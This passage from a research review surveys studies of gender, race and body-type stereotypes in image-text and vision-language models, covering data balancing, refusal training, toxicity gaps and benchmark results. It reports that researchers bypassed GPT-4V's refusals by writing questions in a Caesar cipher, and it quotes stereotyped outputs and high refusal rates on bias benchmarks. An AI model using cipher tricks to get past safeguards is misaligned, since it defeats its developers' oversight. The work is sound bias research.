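Unlike these comparisons, *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of the training data by changing it. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained more than 150 models on WebLI, Google's own collection of web images. Some models were trained on the original data and others on a version in which perceived gender was no longer correlated with occupation.

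To make the balanced version, they gave each image-text pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which set its chance of staying in the data. Let $s$ be 1 if the pair shows or mentions a given gender and 0 otherwise, let $y$ do the same for a given occupation, and let $\pi$ be the share that the gender should have. The weights then have to meet two conditions:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\right| \le \epsilon_D \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]\right| \le \epsilon_R$$

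Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, and the two $\epsilon$ are small tolerances. The first condition gives the gender roughly its target share within each occupation, and the second does so across the whole dataset. Suppose the target is one half and the data contains 800 female and 200 male nurses. Keeping all the men and a quarter of the women would meet the first condition for nurses. The procedure removed about 10% of the pairs in the whole collection.

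Balancing the data narrowed the gap in how strongly the models matched photographs of men and women with occupations, and training for longer on the original data widened it. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also switched some models from one version of the data to the other partway through training. The longer a model trained on balanced data, the smaller the gap became, whether the balanced data came first or last. Because the researchers changed the pairings in the data, these results are much better evidence that the pairings help cause the stereotype than a correlation would be.

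When a picture gave no evidence of gender, a model's general lean towards "man" or "woman" depended mainly on the last data it was trained on, even if that data made up only 10% of training. A short final round of training on balanced data can therefore correct this lean, but it does less to correct stereotypes about occupations.

Some of the occupational bias might survive through indirect links. A model could still associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore made another version of the data, in which they also tried to remove the association between gender and objects such as computers and briefcases. The occupation gap was wider than with simple balancing, probably because the procedure couldn't meet so many conditions at once.

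They used this version for a larger test with SigLIP, a newer type of contrastive model, which they trained on 10 billion examples with and without balancing. The model had to choose which of two pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, showed someone with a given occupation. On FairFace, balancing reduced the gap for the most skewed occupation from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points, which means the model chose the favoured gender about 65% of the time instead of about 69%. On a collection of more everyday scenes, the gap fell from 28.4 to 20.5 points. Accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 77.0% to 77.5%, so the smaller gap didn't come from a worse model.

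Most of the gap remained after balancing, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call "insufficient" on its own. They balanced only gender, so their results don't show whether changing the captions about crime would stop a model from labelling Black men as criminals.

Changes made to training data for other reasons can also affect stereotypes. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, 2024) compared CLIP-style models trained on LAION-400M with and without near-duplicate images, which developers remove to save computing power. Removing them strengthened some biases and weakened others. A modified removal method that took fairness into account did better than the standard one in nearly every case, without losing accuracy on the models' usual tasks.

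## Do GPT-4V and later chat models stereotype the people they describe?

OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse questions that invite stereotypes, instead of changing the training data to weaken those stereotypes.

Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI had outside experts look for failures. Early versions often produced stereotypes and ungrounded inferences when asked to choose between options and explain the choice. Vague requests also caused problems, as when a tester asked for advice for a woman in a picture and the model focused on body weight and body positivity. OpenAI gives examples of such replies but doesn't report how often they occurred or compare them with replies about other people.

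OpenAI described refusing as a conservative approach and hoped that later models could answer low-risk questions about people. In its internal tests after extra training, the model refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences. Half of those refusals were as short as OpenAI wanted, up from 7.5% before the training.

Researchers outside the company later got almost the same result in *VISBIAS* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025). They collected 700 web photographs, ten for each combination of five races, two genders and seven occupations, and asked the models multiple-choice questions about each person's income, education, politics and religion. GPT-4V refused 99.7% of the time and GPT-4o refused every time. Huang and colleagues count a refusal as an unbiased answer, which makes sense only if the aim is to measure what users see.

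To get past the refusals, Huang and colleagues wrote the questions in a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet. GPT-4o still refused, but GPT-4V answered. It linked men with higher education slightly more often than it did women. They measured differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution. GPT-4V's education answers scored about 0.0002 for each gender, roughly the difference between 50% and 52% of people getting a particular answer. Its income answers scored about 0.015 for Black, Middle Eastern and White people, roughly the difference between 50% and 67%. The score doesn't show which group GPT-4V described as richer.

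GPT-4V did answer yes-no questions without the cipher, such as whether the person in the first image was more educated than the person in the second. But it rated one person above the other in only two of 70 pairs.

### What the models write in free text

GPT-4V still described people when users asked for a description, despite its refusal training. Huang and colleagues generated 16 descriptions of each photograph and looked for words that were unusually common in descriptions of one group. For GPT-4V, these included "makeup" for women, "tie" for men, "modesty" for Middle Eastern people, "peppers" for Black people and "pasta" for White people. The food words presumably come from what the cooks in the photographs were making. The photographs differ too much for this test to separate stereotypes from accurate descriptions.

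(Another of their tests found that chat models tie Asian people to Buddhism when filling in a personal form. But the model saw only an image of the form, with no person in it.)

Controlled tests of chat models began with *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024). Fraser and Kiritchenko made 200 synthetic images in matching sets of four (a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman) and showed them to four open models. All four models tended to give men male-dominated jobs, such as doctor rather than nurse. Their answers to direct questions about crime showed no racial gap, but some of the stories they wrote linked Black people to crime.

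Howard and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a far larger scale. They used their 171,000 synthetic images to collect 57 million replies from five open models and another 78,000 per prompt from GPT-4o. The prompts asked for a description, a backstory, a first-person self-description, or five keywords for the person's characteristics or personality.

Most replies were neutral, so the study concentrates on the extremes. Its main measure, MaxToxicity, is the gap between the highest and lowest toxicity scores in a set of matching images. Chance alone produces some gap, which grows with the number of images. Sets that vary body type and race have 30 images, while those that vary body type and gender have 10. The 30-image sets therefore score higher partly because they are larger.

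In a check of 50 replies, a toxicity score of 0.3 separated offensive from inoffensive text almost exactly as human annotators did. BakLLaVA was usually the worst of the open models. When the prompt asked it for personality keywords, a tenth of the sets varying body type and gender had a gap in toxicity scores of at least 0.49, so at least one reply in each of those sets was probably offensive. For GPT-4o, a tenth of the sets had a gap of at least 0.16.

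These extreme cases fell very unevenly across groups:

| Sets varying | Group | Share of extreme cases | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | Black people | 40–50% | 17% |
| Body type and gender | Obese people | 60–80% | 20% |

Both gaps are too large to dismiss, but the toxicity tool may inflate them. It agreed less with the annotators on replies that mentioned the person was Black, and it sometimes flagged harmless sentences because they also mentioned a weapon. The word "fat" can also raise the score when it only describes the picture. But BakLLaVA also used "lazy" and "unprofessional" unusually often for obese Latino people, and a photograph can't show that someone is either.

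The stereotyped words for Black men included "rapper" and "jail" from open models, and "poverty" and "gang-related" from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's list needs some caution because a word could be included after only three uses in about 12,000 replies, as long as it was at least twice as common as with other groups. But the lists also miss many stereotypes, because the automatic filter found only 29% of the words that human annotators considered stereotypical.

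Some differences also appeared in ordinary replies. Even within the same occupation, all the open models used the fewest words about competence for obese and old people. One model, LLaVA-7b, wrote backstories three times as long for White women as for Indian women.

Howard and colleagues also had the open models rate people from 1 to 10 as job candidates and employees. The ratings mostly showed no meaningful gap by race or gender, and BakLLaVA rated Black people among the highest. But the models tended to rate obese people lower on first impressions, job performance, warmth and competence, though three models suggested higher salaries for some obese groups.

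### How much comes from the language model?

To see how much of this was already in the language models, Howard and colleagues replaced each image with a sentence describing the person in it. The toxicity gaps of the chat models correlated with those of the language models they were built on (coefficients between 0.50 and 0.77). Some of the bias therefore probably came from text and predated the vision encoder. But the correlation doesn't show how much, and the comparison isn't exact, because the sentence named the person's race or body type while the image only showed it. The gaps were usually larger with images than with text for BakLLaVA and the two larger LLaVA models, but not for InstructBLIP or the small LLaVA-Gemma.

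Telling the models not to judge people by such characteristics gave mixed results. One version of this instruction lowered the 90th percentile of MaxToxicity by 0.21 for LLaVA-13b but raised it by 0.08 for LLaVA-Gemma.

The synthetic images could have caused some of these problems, so Howard and colleagues repeated the keyword test on 4,934 real photographs from PATA. They report that all five models were most toxic about Black people, but their numbers show a clear gap for only two. For BakLLaVA, the 90th percentile of toxicity was 0.22 to 0.25 for Black people and 0.14 to 0.17 for everyone else, and LLaVA-7b had a similar gap at lower levels. The other three models showed slight differences or none. All of these figures are below the 0.3 at which annotators began to find replies offensive. The synthetic images don't fully explain the racial pattern, but the evidence from real photographs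 is much weaker. PATA also doesn't have matched sets of images, so clothes and settings could explain part of the gap.

### Guesses about income, education and safety

Chen and colleagues edited only the faces in real photographs, so the rest of each photograph stayed the same. They showed their 480 images to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek-VL2. In one test, they gave the model two versions of the same photograph and asked it to choose who probably earned more, who was better educated, or whom it would feel more comfortable asking for directions.

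Men tended to win the income comparisons and women the safety comparisons. Black women lost nearly every income comparison in several models, while White men often won. Ten groups make 45 possible pairings, such as Black women against White men, and the table shows the share of pairings in which one group won more than 90% of the time.

| Model | Income | Education | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 68% | 7% |
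| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 74% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 63% | 1% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 59% | 16% | 28% |

These numbers are striking, but the prompt asked the models to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if those judgments reflect stereotypes. A model that knows the stereotypes but would never apply them unprompted could give the same answers. Forced choices also hide the size of a preference, since even a slight one can decide every comparison if it is consistent. I therefore read this test as evidence that the models can reproduce common stereotypes on request.

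The multiple-choice test is closer to an ordinary question. It showed the models one person at a time and asked for a salary bracket and education level based only on appearance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered, although GPT-4o had refused nearly identical questions every time. DeepSeek-VL2 gave almost everyone the same answer, so its results are not very informative. The other four models put men in higher salary brackets than women, with the largest gap in GPT-5, and mostly put White people above other groups.

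The education answers were less consistent. GPT-5 gave women more education than men here, but favoured men when it was asked to choose between two people. Even the salary gaps are somewhat uncertain, because all the images come from 48 photographs. When Chen and colleagues resampled those photographs, the average gender gap was clearly different from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, and the racial gap in four.

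In the last test, the model played a hiring manager and recommended a salary based on a portrait, an occupation and a short biography. Each portrait appeared with 50 biographies, for a total of 24,000 combinations. Chen and colleagues emphasise that changing the face could change the salary, especially for CEOs. But in their significance tests, they found no reliable overall effect of race or gender for GPT-5 or Gemini, though they did find an overall effect of race for Llama.

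Overall averages can hide gaps that run in opposite directions in different occupations. This may be true of Gemini, which had significant racial gaps for cooks, nurses and teachers. It seems less likely for GPT-5, where only one of 18 tests on individual occupations was significant, about what chance would produce. GPT-5's stereotypes about income may have mattered so little here because a biography gives the model better information than a face does.

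### Measuring stereotypes when a model refuses

Refusals can distort all of these comparisons, particularly if they are more common for some groups. When Howard and colleagues asked GPT-4o for keywords about a person's characteristics, it refused for 4.0% of obese men and 5.9% of obese women, but for only 0.6% to 1.5% of people in the other body-type and age groups. If the refusals replaced insulting replies, they made GPT-4o look less biased than it is. Howard and colleagues think this is possible but couldn't check it. The refusals are also unequal treatment in themselves, since GPT-4o refused the same request about five times as often when the person in the picture was obese.

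Chen and colleagues had to discard 19% of their paired comparisons, mostly because of refusals, and 35% of those about safety. The share they kept was the same for men and women, but in the safety test it differed by about 11% between races. The safety results therefore cover only the comparisons that the models did not refuse.

Refusals are a bigger problem for older tests. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, sampled 300 prompts from each of four existing benchmarks. GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of them, depending on the benchmark, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%. Some open models also refused most of the prompts.

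The researchers attached a FairFace portrait with a note such as "I've attached my photo" and then asked for something unrelated to the picture, such as a story about an imaginary person. None of the models refused. The researchers then compared the characters' jobs and personalities across users of different genders and races. Mechanics appeared more often in stories for men, and nurses in stories for women. Lawyers appeared more often in stories for White users, and health workers in stories for Black users.

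Two other tasks used the same photographs. In one, the model explained a college-level term, and another language model judged which user had received the more technical explanation. In the other, the model answered exam questions, and the researchers compared its accuracy between groups. All scores run from 0 to 100, where 0 means no difference. The table gives the gender scores of four of the 20 models.

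| Model | Stories | Explanations | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| InternVL3-14B | 37.6 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

GPT-5 also had the lowest score for race in stories, at 16.8. Part of every score is due to chance, as with MaxToxicity. Even if the photographs had no influence, a job that appears in ten stories would split evenly between men and women only about a quarter of the time. The difference between 14.5 and 48.0 is therefore more informative than GPT-5 scoring above zero.

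A model's score on one task barely predicts its score on another. Across the 20 models, gender scores for stories and explanations correlate at about −0.1. InternVL3.5-14B had the highest gender score for stories but one of the lower ones for explanations. The models don't seem to have a single underlying level of bias that any one of these tasks could measure.

The story test is also a doubtful guide to how a model would describe a pictured person. A model might give a female user a female main character, which Hirota and colleagues accept as harmless personalisation, and then make the character a nurse because it associates nursing with women. That is a stereotype, but it could come entirely from the language model, without any inference about the user's own job. A model can also get a low score by ignoring the photograph. GPT-5's low score is good news for people who attach a selfie to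 an unrelated request, but it is weaker evidence of how GPT-5 would describe them if asked.

The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and no published study yet seems to test how models released in 2026 describe people in pictures. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) comes closest, covering GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It compares stereotypes in the stories these models write with those in generated images, and finds similar rates in the stories and in single generated photographs. Neither task requires a model to describe a person in a picture.
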